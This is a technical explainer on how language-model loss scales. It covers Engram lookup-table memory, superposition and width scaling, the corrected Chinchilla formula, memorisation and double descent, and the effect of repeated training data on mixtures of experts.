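A router needs the token's current vector to choose experts, and each chosen expert then requires several matrix multiplications. A lookup table can take much less computation if the text itself determines which row to read. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes both mixtures of experts and lookup tables as explicit memory, meaning storage with its own rules for access.

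DeepSeek's version, Engram, uses the last few tokens as the address. Suppose the text has just reached "bridge" after "Golden" and "Gate". The layer works as follows:

1. It replaces each token with a standard form, so that "Bridge" and "bridge" count as the same token. This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash function, converts the last two tokens into a row number. Eight such formulas give rows in eight different tables, and another eight do the same for the last three tokens.
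3. The layer joins the 16 rows into one vector and multiplies it by two matrices to get a key and a value.
4. It compares the key with the token's stream to calculate a gate between 0 and 1, multiplies the value by the gate, and adds the result to the stream after a small operation that mixes in nearby tokens.

The tables have far fewer rows than the nearly 10 billion possible pairs of tokens, so different phrases have to share rows. But two phrases rarely share all eight of their rows, and the gate can suppress a value that does not fit the context. In the trained model, the gate was often high at the end of names and fixed phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

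Only 16 rows are active for each token, however long the tables are. Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of inactive parameters between experts and tables. In models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was lowest with 20–25% in the tables. In the larger model, the loss was 1.711, compared with 1.725 with experts alone. A model with 60% in the tables did about as well as one with none, and larger shares did worse. The last few tokens cannot identify everything the model needs to know, so tables cannot replace experts entirely.

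The researchers then trained larger models. Engram-27B has the same total number of parameters as MoE-27B but uses 5.7 billion of them for tables instead of experts. Engram-40B has larger tables.

| | Dense-4B | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion |
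| Parameters in tables | None | None | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Validation loss | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

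Surprisingly, replacing some experts with tables improved BBH by 5 points but TriviaQA by only 1.9. Cheng, Tian and colleagues suggest that the early layers no longer have to recognise names and common phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. As evidence, activations in layer 5 of Engram-27B most resembled those in about layer 12 of MoE-27B. Similar activations do not prove that the layers do the same work, but the explanation fits the scores.

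Switching off the trained model's tables showed the opposite pattern. The model kept 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension but only 29–44% on factual questions. On TriviaQA it kept 29%, which implies a score of about 15, less than half that of the much smaller dense model. The model clearly depended on its tables for facts, but the test overstates how many facts they contain, because the other layers were never trained to work without them.

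Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so software can start fetching the rows before the model reaches the layer that uses them. The tables can therefore stay in a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but much more plentiful than the memory on its AI chips. Cheng, Tian and colleagues added a table with 100 billion parameters to dense models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Keeping the table in ordinary memory reduced tokens processed per second by 1.9% and 2.8%, respectively. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving such tables into pooled memory to reduce hardware costs further.

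## How loss falls as models get wider

Mixtures of experts and lookup tables add weights without widening the residual stream. Designers of dense models usually widen the stream as they add weights, and the loss falls smoothly. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that much of this fall comes from reduced interference between features. A wider stream leaves more room between feature directions, so the model can read the features with smaller errors. They predict that the loss from interference is proportional to 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the stream.

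### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses *n* feature values to *d* numbers and then reconstructs the values with a ReLU. They changed the data so that some features are more common than others. The features are numbered from most to least common. Feature *i* is active with probability pᵢ, and when active it has a random value between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is active per input.

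When a network has only *d* dimensions to represent a larger number of features, it can use weak or strong superposition. In weak superposition, it gives the *d* most common features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. In strong superposition, it gives nearly every feature a direction, but the directions overlap.

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to move the network between these states. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature's vector slightly at each training step. The vectors of common features recover because representing those features lowers the loss, but the vectors of rare features shrink to almost nothing. They also used negative weight decay, which pushes every vector's length towards 1 and so keeps rare features in the network.

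In networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, the lengths clustered near 0 or 1, so the represented features were easy to count. Small or negative weight decay left nearly all 1,000 represented, while strong weight decay left about *d*, the number of dimensions. Very strong decay removed even some features that the network had room for.

### The loss from dropped features

In weak superposition, the represented features cause no error, so the loss comes only from the dropped ones. The best the network can do for a dropped feature is to output its average value. If the feature is rare, the expected squared error is close to its probability times 4/3, the average square of a random number between 0 and 2. The total is

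loss ≈ (4/3) · Σ pᵢ, summed over all *i* > *d*.

Suppose the probabilities follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to 1/*i*^α. If α is above 1 and *n* is much larger than *d*, replacing the sum with an integral gives

loss ∝ 1/*d*^(α−1).

For α = 1.5, the loss falls as 1/√*d*, so halving the loss takes four times the width. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

Word frequencies in ordinary text fall roughly as 1/*i* (Zipf's law). Here α is 1, so the formula no longer applies and the loss is instead proportional to ln(*n*/*d*). Each doubling of the width therefore lowers the loss by the same absolute amount. With 50,000 features, increasing the width from 1,024 to 2,048 dimensions would lower the loss by 18%, and increasing it from 4,096 to 8,192 would lower it by 28%.

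### The loss from overlaps

In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. Before the offset and the ReLU, the squared error that an active feature *j* causes in the reading of feature *i* is proportional to their squared overlap, (wᵢ · wⱼ)². Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so the squared overlap averages 1/*d*.

Without correction, these errors would be far too large. With 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, they would add up to about ten times the loss from representing nothing. Negative offsets and the ReLU remove most of them, at the cost of slightly lowering the reading of the active feature. When the width doubles, a typical overlap shrinks by a factor of √2, and the offsets can shrink by the same factor. Every remaining squared error then halves, which gives

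loss ∝ 1/*d*.

This argument is informal. Liu and colleagues could not solve for the best weights and relied on experiments to check the result. They found that trained vectors spread out more evenly than random ones, but the average squared overlap still fell as 1/*d*.

The frequencies matter again if they are very uneven. In the experiments, roughly the *d*²/2 most common features had vectors longer than 1 and small, even overlaps. Liu and colleagues conjecture that when frequencies fall steeply, nearly all the loss comes from the features beyond this group. The sum then starts at *d*²/2 instead of *d*, so the loss falls as 1/*d*^(2(α−1)).

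| Feature frequencies | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | Not a power law | About 1/*d* |
| 1/*i* (α = 1) | Not a power law | About 1/*d* |
| 1/*i*^1.2 | 1/*d*^0.2 | About 1/*d* |
| 1/*i*^1.5 | 1/*d*^0.5 | About 1/*d* |
| 1/*i*² | 1/*d* | About 1/*d*² |

Larger networks, with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, supported the prediction. Liu and colleagues tried feature frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law with α = 1.2, and linearly. In strong superposition, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, respectively. In weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies produced a power-law loss. Increasing the average number of active features raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

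The 1/*d* law is compatible with the fact that *d* dimensions can hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The exponential result applies when the tolerance for overlap is fixed, while the 1/*d* law describes how the overlap between a fixed number of features shrinks as the width grows.

### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues argue that the result for squared error also holds for language models, which minimise −log *p*. Suppose the final vector points exactly in the correct token's direction in the output matrix. The other tokens' scores then depend on their overlaps with that direction. When the overlaps are small, the loss can be expanded in powers of them. The first-order terms largely cancel because some overlaps are positive and others negative, and what is left should depend more on the text than on the width. The second-order terms are the squared overlaps,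 which average 1/*d*.

To test this, the researchers treated each token as a feature and examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a clearly nonzero vector in the output matrix, although the vocabularies are much larger than the widths, so these models are in strong superposition by the toy model's definition. Token frequencies fell roughly as 1/*i*, a distribution even enough for the 1/*d* law to apply. The average squared overlaps also seemed to follow 1/*d*, but the data were so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

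They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/*d*^β + constant.

The fit used the same C and β for all the models and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection, for 18 fitted numbers in total. These separate constants account for irreducible loss and for differences in training data and vocabulary. The fitted exponent β was 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1 but more than two error bars below it.

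A second estimate comes from the Chinchilla models. Their parameter count *N* grew as the 2.52 power of their width, and Besiroglu and colleagues found in a reanalysis that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as *N*^−0.35. Multiplying the two exponents gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

### The price of halving the width term

If the law is exact, halving the width term requires doubling the width. With a fixed number of blocks, this quadruples the parameters. The Chinchilla models also gained blocks as they widened, so doubling the width in the same way multiplies the parameters by 2^2.52, or about 5.7. For example, a model with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096 has 6.4 billion weights in its blocks. Halving its width term would take about 26 billion weights with the same number of blocks, or 37 billion if blocks were added as in the Chinchilla models.

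With the fitted exponent of 0.91, halving the width-dependent part of the loss requires 2.14 times the width, compared with 2 times for an exponent of 1. That means 4.6 times the parameters at fixed depth and 6.8 times on the Chinchilla path.

Each further halving of the width term requires more additional weights and lowers the loss by a smaller amount. If the width term of the 32-block model is 0.2 nats, doubling the width at fixed depth adds 19 billion weights and lowers the loss by 0.1 nats. Doubling it again adds 77 billion weights and lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, so the second doubling requires eight times as many added weights per nat as the first.

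### Objections to the 1/*d* explanation

Tokens are convenient features to study because researchers can count them and read their vectors directly from the weights. But a language model also represents grammar, topics, people and much else, and nobody knows how many such features there are or how common each one is. If their frequencies fall off much more steeply than those of tokens, the toy model no longer predicts that loss falls as 1/*d*.

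Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis is also limited to the output matrix. It shows that token directions overlap at the last step of the model, but it doesn't show that interference in the earlier layers follows the same law or accounts for the loss.

The toy model has no feedforward layers. In real models these layers grow with the stream, and the number of facts they can store and features they can compute grows roughly with *d*². A wider model may therefore have a lower loss because its feedforward layers store more facts and compute more features, because it reads its features more accurately, or both. Comparing models of different widths cannot separate these effects when everything in them grows together. The law also does not predict the loss of a model that gains hidden neurons while its stream stays the same width. Much of the growth from the smaller OLMo 2 model to the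 larger one was of this kind.

Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many neurons perform the same task with independent errors. Averaging over twice as many neurons halves the squared error, so the loss again falls as 1/*d*. They consider this theory less relevant to language models, which have too few neurons for their features. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. A correct prediction would be much stronger evidence than a matching exponent.

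### Skills learned in order of frequency

The main rival explanation is that the power law comes from the data. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which it learns in order, starting with those it uses most often. A larger model has room for more skills, and its remaining loss comes from the ones it has not learned.

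The mathematics is the same as for weak superposition, with skills in place of features. If every skill takes the same number of parameters and the frequencies fall as 1/*i*^α, the loss falls as 1/*N*^(α−1). The Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 would require α = 1.35. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted language models' predictions into skills using the models' gradients. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow a power law, with an exponent that matches the observed scaling.

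If skills had the same frequencies as tokens, with α = 1, the predicted exponent would be zero, which *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes is clearly wrong. But the frequencies can differ, so this is a problem only if they are closely tied.

Training time provides another check. A skill that is half as common should take twice as long to learn, so the time to learn skill *i* grows as *i*^α. After *t* steps, the model has learned about *t*^(1/α) skills, and the loss falls as 1/*t*^((α−1)/α). For α = 1.35, the predicted exponent is 0.26. The original Chinchilla paper reported 0.28 for the amount of training data, which grows with the number of steps, but the reanalysis found 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* also reports that the theory usually underestimates this exponent.

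Factors other than frequency may also affect the order in which models learn skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. It also cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that did not show in the average, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence against discrete skills.

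The two explanations predict different effects from changing the training data. If skills are learned in order of frequency, making rare skills more common should change the exponent. In strong superposition, the exponent should stay near 1 as long as the frequencies remain fairly even, and only the coefficient C should change. Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory may be right at different stages of training. A theory based on the statistics of language predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which fits early training, while later training follows a steeper law.

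### Separate terms for width, depth and time

Loss cannot depend on width alone. Kaplan and colleagues' 6-block model was 2.7 times as wide as their 48-block model, so the width term in its loss should have been 2.7 times smaller, yet the two models' losses were within 3% of each other. Having fewer blocks must have increased the wider model's loss.

Liu and Gore therefore give depth its own term, and training time another:

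loss = A/τ^(1/3) + B/*d* + C/ℓ + irreducible loss.

Here ℓ is the number of blocks, and τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, so a step with a larger learning rate counts for more. A, B and C are constants that depend on the data and the architecture. The three terms have different explanations:

- The width term comes from overlapping features, as in the toy model.
- The depth term assumes that most layers do similar work and that their errors are independent. Averaging over twice as many layers then halves the squared error.
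- The time term comes from the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. As the model's predictions become confident, the gradients shrink in a way that slows learning to a 1/3 power.

The evidence is best for the time term. Liu and Gore measured the losses of eight Pythia models at 13 points in training, and the part that shrank with training followed the same curve for all of them. When they fitted the exponent for four of the models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. For width and depth, they fitted three constants to the final losses of only the six largest models, and they call this evidence less conclusive. The Chinchilla models cover more combinations of width and depth and also fit the formula, though the exponents were fixed in advance. In slides for their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues report fitting separate width and depth terms, with exponents of 0.98 and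 1.15, both fairly close to 1.

The formula also gives the best ratio of width to depth. Making a model 1% wider at a fixed parameter count removes about 2% of its blocks, so the width term falls by 1% and the depth term rises by 2%. Loss is lowest when these changes cancel, which happens when the width term is twice the depth term. This condition holds at a fixed ratio of width to depth, and Liu and Gore used it to get their figure of 64 for the Chinchilla models.

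If a model keeps this ratio as it grows, its parameter count grows as *d*³. Halving both terms then takes eight times the parameters, so the loss above its floor falls as 1/*N*^(1/3), with an exponent close to the measured 0.35. Quadrupling the parameters by widening alone halves the width term but leaves the depth term unchanged, which removes a third of the loss due to limited size. Growing width and depth together removes 37% of that loss for the same number of parameters.

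Liu and Gore also propose that the exponents are the same for all current language models, so better data or architectures can change only the constants. They expect this to hold for mixtures of experts too, but present it as a hypothesis.

One toy model gives a different exponent for training time. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce 1,024 features, either with one dimension per feature or through a narrower layer with fixed random directions. Without superposition, the networks learned common features first, and the exponent depended on the data. In one case it was 0.09, so halving the loss takes roughly 2,000 times as many steps. With superposition, the networks learned all the features in parallel, and the loss fell roughly as 1/*t* in the middle of training, regardless of how common each feature was. The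 difference from the 1/3 power may come from the loss function, which was squared error with no softmax.

### Width against depth in 152 small models

Sun and colleagues started from the same trade-off between width and depth. Among the shapes they tested, validation loss was lowest with 6 blocks at 0.3 million parameters, 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million. Their fitted curve gives only 15 and 32 blocks for the two larger sizes, so it is a rough guide even within the range they tested.

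These models are much deeper for their width than they would be under the Chinchilla fit. With standard proportions, a model with 50 million parameters and 40 blocks would have a width of about 320, only 8 times its number of blocks. The ratio of 64 clearly does not apply to every model, but this does not refute Liu and Gore's formula, which is meant for large, well-trained models.

Sun and colleagues also looked for a property of the trained models that could explain which shapes do well. They measured sensitivity, which is how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input. The measure is higher when many changes affect the output in the same way. At each of the five sizes from 10 million to 50 million parameters, shapes with lower losses were less sensitive, and the correlation between loss and sensitivity was at least 0.95. The relation disappeared at 1 million and 1.6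 million parameters.

They think a good shape amplifies errors less as they pass through the network. In a simple linear model with noisy data, they proved that fitting the noise raises both sensitivity and prediction error. For language models, they have only the correlation as evidence. Among the best shapes at each size, parameter count alone predicted the loss better than sensitivity did.

To check their fitted curve, they left out one size at a time and predicted its losses from the others. The typical error was 0.070 nats, compared with 0.072 for a simpler formula that gives depth and width separate contributions. But the simpler formula was better for choosing a shape. The shapes chosen with it had losses 0.0016 above the best tested shape on average, compared with 0.0060 for those chosen with the fitted curve.

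## When more parameters stop improving performance

The formulas for width and depth predict that loss keeps falling as a model grows. In practice, each increase in parameters may lower the loss by less than the last, a pattern called diminishing returns. The loss may also plateau, falling too little to measure, because something other than the number of parameters limits the model. Extra parameters can also raise the loss on new text.

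### More parameters, same data

Researchers at DeepMind fitted the best-known formula for both model size and data to their Chinchilla models in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the irreducible loss. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants.

The published constants were wrong, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula with DeepMind's constants fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values. The corrected formula is

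loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The old constants gave about 70 training tokens per parameter as the best use of computation. The new ones give about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

The table uses the corrected formula for models that all train on 200 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
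|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2,000 | 0.796 | 0.153 | 2.766 | |
| 1 billion | 200 | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.328 | 0.438 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 0.197 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 0.072 | 0.153 | 2.042 | 0.088 |
| 1 trillion | 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.153 | 2.003 | 0.040 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the size term by 0.45, so each gain is less than half the one before. The data term does not change, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.970 on this amount of text.

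At 10 billion parameters, doubling either the parameters or the training text lowers the loss by 0.034. At 100 billion, doubling the text still lowers it by 0.034, but doubling the parameters lowers it by only 0.015. Either change roughly doubles the computation needed for training, so at 100 billion parameters, adding text is the better use of computation.

The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The last row is especially doubtful. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the losses were far higher than the formula predicts. They could not explain the gap. A model with a trillion parameters and 0.2 tokens per parameter might therefore do worse than the table suggests.

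### The uncertain floor

E is the loss that the formula predicts for an infinitely large model with infinite data. Nobody can measure it directly, so its estimated value depends on the shape of the fitted curve. It also depends on the text and how that text is split into tokens, so the value 1.82 is not a general property of English. If the extrapolation is right, the true unpredictability of the text is at most E, and a better architecture might get below E.

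The corrected estimate of the loss floor has a standard error of 0.03, but the original estimate, based on many of the same runs, was 0.12 lower. The uncertainty about the floor is therefore comparable to the size term at 100 billion parameters, which is only 0.07 and is the most that adding parameters could still reduce the loss.

In a more extreme example, Liew and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to two families of mixtures of experts that were trained on the same text and differed only in the number of experts. One fit gave an irreducible loss of 1.08 and the other gave 2.0. These values may contain mistakes, because the other constants they print do not reproduce the losses they measured. But fits over a narrow range of model sizes often determine the irreducible loss poorly, so a loss curve that looks flat is weak evidence that a model has reached the limit of what anyone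 could predict.

### Newer formulas

No newer formula has clearly replaced Chinchilla's, which is still widely used. The main criticism is that it adds the size and data terms, so growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would lower the loss by 0.197 whether it trains on 2 billion tokens or 2 trillion.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on 404 existing training runs. They estimated how the benefit of extra parameters changes as the amount of text grows, which should be zero if the two terms are independent. Instead, extra parameters generally helped more when there was more text. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power:

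loss = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. If k is below 1, a shortage of data reduces the benefit of extra parameters. For example, suppose k = 1/2 and a larger model lowers the size term from 0.09 to 0.04. With unlimited data, the loss above the floor falls from 0.3 to 0.2. With a data term of 0.16, that loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.45.

The new formula was usually more accurate than Chinchilla's. When Videau and colleagues predicted the losses of models larger than those used for fitting, the average error fell from 1.48% to 0.47% on the existing runs and from 0.83% to 0.39% on 134 runs of their own. For runs with both much larger models and much more text, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own runs but barely changed on the existing ones. The 2025 Farseer formula did worse than Chinchilla's in six of the eight comparisons that used all the available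 runs for fitting.

An error of 1.48% is about 0.03 nats at a loss of 2.04, nearly as large as the gain in the last row of the table. The best number of tokens per parameter for a given budget also depends on the formula, and the two formulas can differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest current training runs.

In both formulas, the loss always falls as *N* grows, so they can describe diminishing returns but cannot predict that a larger model will do worse.

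### Room to memorise

A larger model can do worse if it has enough capacity to memorise its training data instead of learning general patterns. Morris and colleagues observed the boundary between the two when they trained models on different amounts of web text. With more text, a model memorised more bits until it reached its capacity, which they had measured as about 3.6 bits per parameter. With still more text, it memorised less and predicted new text better.

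Loss on new text rose as the information in the training collection approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the information exceeded that capacity. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the loss falls, rises and falls again. One possible reason for the second fall is that a model without room to store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

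The boundary corresponds to little text by the standards of large models. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token, each token carries about 2.9 bits, so 3.6 bits per parameter is enough to memorise about 1.25 tokens per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 10 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,500 times as many. A model also needs many passes over the same text to memorise this much. Spare capacity is therefore a danger mainly when a model trains repeatedly on a small collection of text.

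### Examples in superposition

A toy model shows what may happen inside a network at this boundary. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) used the network that compresses sparse features and rebuilds them with a ReLU. Earlier experiments had trained it on an endless supply of new examples, but this one reused the same *T* examples throughout training. The network had only two dimensions to represent 10,000 features, each active in one example in a thousand.

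With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the examples themselves formed a regular polygon with *T* corners. The network was representing each training example as if it were a feature, in superposition with the others. To measure this, Henighan and colleagues calculated the share of a dimension that each example has to itself:

share of example *i* = |hᵢ|² / Σ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the compressed vector of example *i*, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum is over all examples. For *T* vectors of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, the squared overlaps add up to *T*/2, so each example's share is 2/*T*. The trained networks matched this value.

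With many examples, the network instead represented five of the real features, arranged in a pentagon, and mostly ignored the others. With an intermediate number of examples, the arrangement was messy and the loss on new examples was higher than with either fewer or more. Henighan and colleagues then varied both the number of dimensions and the number of examples, and found combinations where adding dimensions made the network worse on new data.

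Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the main result in a comment published with the paper, although his transitions occurred at somewhat different dataset sizes. He also found that, in two dimensions, the network switched to real features once each feature had appeared about 10 times, whatever its frequency. Stronger weight decay did not change this threshold. The network seems to need several examples of a feature in different combinations before it can separate that feature from the others.

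Jermyn also repeated single examples within a large dataset. Suppose the dataset has *T* examples and each of *n* features is active with probability *q*. Learning one feature helps on about *Tq* examples. Memorising one example that appears *R* times gets about *nq* active features right each time, for a total benefit of *Rnq*. Memorising is therefore the better use of space when *R* is larger than *T*/*n*, up to a constant factor. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, *T*/*n* is 3, and an example that appeared five times took the place of one of the five features.

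This last result suggests that memorising a repeated example can displace a general feature, a harm that measuring spare capacity would not reveal. But the networks had only a few dimensions and were trained only to reconstruct their input. Henighan and colleagues expect their account to be too simple for real models.

### Which solution a model learns first

A model with room to memorise will not necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime *p*, a task with an exact rule. The models saw half of all possible pairs of numbers during training and had to answer the rest. They could memorise the training answers or learn the rule.

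The smallest models could neither memorise the answers nor learn the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule without first memorising the answers, even when their measured capacity was more than enough to memorise them. Models larger than these showed grokking, memorising the answers first and learning the rule later.

Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how many passes each model needed to learn the rule, and how many it needed to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Both numbers fall as models grow, but memorisation speeds up faster. Fitted to ten primes from 97 to 139, the two times are

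passes to learn the rule ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · *p*^−0.452 · *N*^−1.11

passes to memorise ≈ 2.94 · exp(15.5*f*),

where *f* is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill.

For *p* = 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, and a model with 55,000 parameters has enough capacity to memorise them. With 150,000 parameters, the formulas give about 170 passes to learn the rule and 880 to memorise the answers, so the model learns the rule first. The two times are equal at about 240,000 parameters. With 500,000, the model memorises the answers after about 16 passes and learns the rule after about 45. These figures are rough, and grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than the size at which the two measured times were equal.

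By these formulas, the largest model takes the fewest passes to learn the rule. Its extra capacity does not stop it from generalising, but if training ends as soon as it has learned the training answers, it will only have memorised them.

More data favours learning the rule over memorising the pairs. The number of pairs grows with *p*², and the formulas predict that above *p* ≈ 168 no model size reliably favours memorisation. Some exceptions occurred up to *p* = 191, but at 197 and 199 no model size showed grokking in all ten runs. The task has a short, exact rule, so it is unclear how well these results apply to language.

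### Repeated text

Language models increasingly train on the same text more than once, because good new text is running out. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li et al., 2026) found that repetition harms mixtures of experts more than it harms dense models.

Their models had 80 million, 200 million or 1 billion active parameters. For most experiments, they fixed the total number of training tokens at 20 per active parameter and varied only how many were distinct. The smallest models, for example, always trained on 1.6 billion tokens, which could be 1.6 billion distinct tokens seen once or 50 million seen 32 times.

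The table gives averages over five runs for models with 80 million active parameters. The mixture of experts uses 4 of 64 experts for each token. Held-out loss is the average over 11 collections of text that the models did not train on.

| | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 82 million | 244 million |
| Training loss, 1 pass | 4.57 | 4.26 |
| Training loss, 32 passes | 4.27 | 3.17 |
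| Held-out loss, 1 pass | 4.81 | 4.46 |
| Held-out loss, 32 passes | 5.48 | 6.32 |

The mixture of experts was better than the dense model by 0.35 after one pass but worse by 0.84 after 32, although its training loss was much lower. It had fit the 50 million training tokens more closely but learned less that applied to other text. Performance began to decline at about 4 passes for mixtures of experts and about 8 for dense models, and the dense models became better somewhere between 16 and 32.

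The damage from repetition depended mainly on total parameters. Repetition harmed a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it harmed mixtures of experts with 158 million to 244 million total parameters, even though the mixtures used only 80 million for each token. This is consistent with the finding that inactive experts store facts nearly as densely as other weights. The extra storage helps when there is enough to learn, but it also gives the model more room to memorise a small training set.

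The way a router divides text among experts may add to the problem. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore sees much the same small part of the text on every pass. But Jha and colleagues doubt that routing is the main cause, because dropout greatly reduced the damage and did not appear to do so by making routing more flexible. They suspect that the experts become too specialised. In models with 128 experts, removing one expert did 2.3 times as much damage after 32 passes as after a single pass.

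With strong dropout, mixtures of experts did better than dense models even at 64 passes over the data. Randomly switching off the output of whole layers or experts also helped. Weight decay had little effect at the strengths tested. No method made repeated text as good as new text, and strong dropout raised the loss when there was little repetition.

The pattern was similar for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. It also held when the smallest models trained on four times as many tokens. However, all the models were small, and most of their scores on multiple-choice tests were close to chance, so the evidence comes from losses rather than useful abilities.

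### Fixed budgets

More parameters can also raise the loss when they use up a resource that the model needs for something else. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so with a fixed amount of computation, a model ten times as large can train on only a tenth as much text. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. With the same computation, the loss would be 2.24 for either a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens or a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens.

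Memory imposes a similar trade-off on mixtures of experts. For a model with ℓ blocks, the count by Liew and colleagues gives

total ≈ ℓ*d*²(4 + 3*E*/*g*)

active ≈ ℓ*d*²(4 + 3*k*/*g*),

where each token uses *k* of the *E* experts, and each expert has *d*/*g* hidden neurons. The 4 stands for attention, which every token uses. If the total cannot grow, a larger *E* forces ℓ*d*² down, so the model must become narrower or shallower.

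Suppose a model has room for 10 billion weights, *g* is 4, and each token uses one expert in 16.

| Experts | Chosen per token | Attention weights | Active expert weights | All active weights | Loss compared with 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 1.43 billion | 0.54 billion | 1.96 billion | |
| 64 | 4 | 0.77 billion | 0.58 billion | 1.35 billion | 0.35% higher |
| 128 | 8 | 0.40 billion | 0.60 billion | 1.00 billion | 0.7% higher |
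| 256 | 16 | 0.20 billion | 0.61 billion | 0.82 billion | 1.0% higher |

The number of active expert weights hardly changes. Nearly all the reduction in active weights comes from attention, which shrinks because the residual stream is narrower or there are fewer blocks.

The last column comes from a formula that Liew and colleagues fitted to models with about 30 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on 9 billion tokens:

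loss ∝ total^−0.052 · *E*^0.023 · *k*^−0.018

Doubling both the number of experts (*E*) and the number chosen each time (*k*) raises the loss by only 0.35%, which is within the variation of about 0.4% between runs with different random seeds. But the penalty appeared consistently in comparisons of models with 128 and 256 experts over a range of sizes and amounts of text. The penalty is much larger if *k* stays the same. Going from 32 to 256 experts with two chosen each time would raise the loss by 4.9% and cut the active weights to 0.28 billion.

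This is consistent with the finding by Li, Rothermel and colleagues that loss keeps falling as designers add inactive experts. Their models took up more memory as the number of experts grew, so the rest of the model did not have to shrink. Liew and colleagues recommend filling the available memory first, then using as many experts per token as the computation budget allows, while keeping the total number of experts no larger than necessary.

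### The end of the width law

The width term should eventually disappear even with unlimited data and memory. Liu and colleagues attribute the 1/*d* fall in loss to feature directions overlapping less in a wider stream. If the stream has as many dimensions as there are features, every feature can have a direction perpendicular to all the others, which leaves no interference for further width to reduce.

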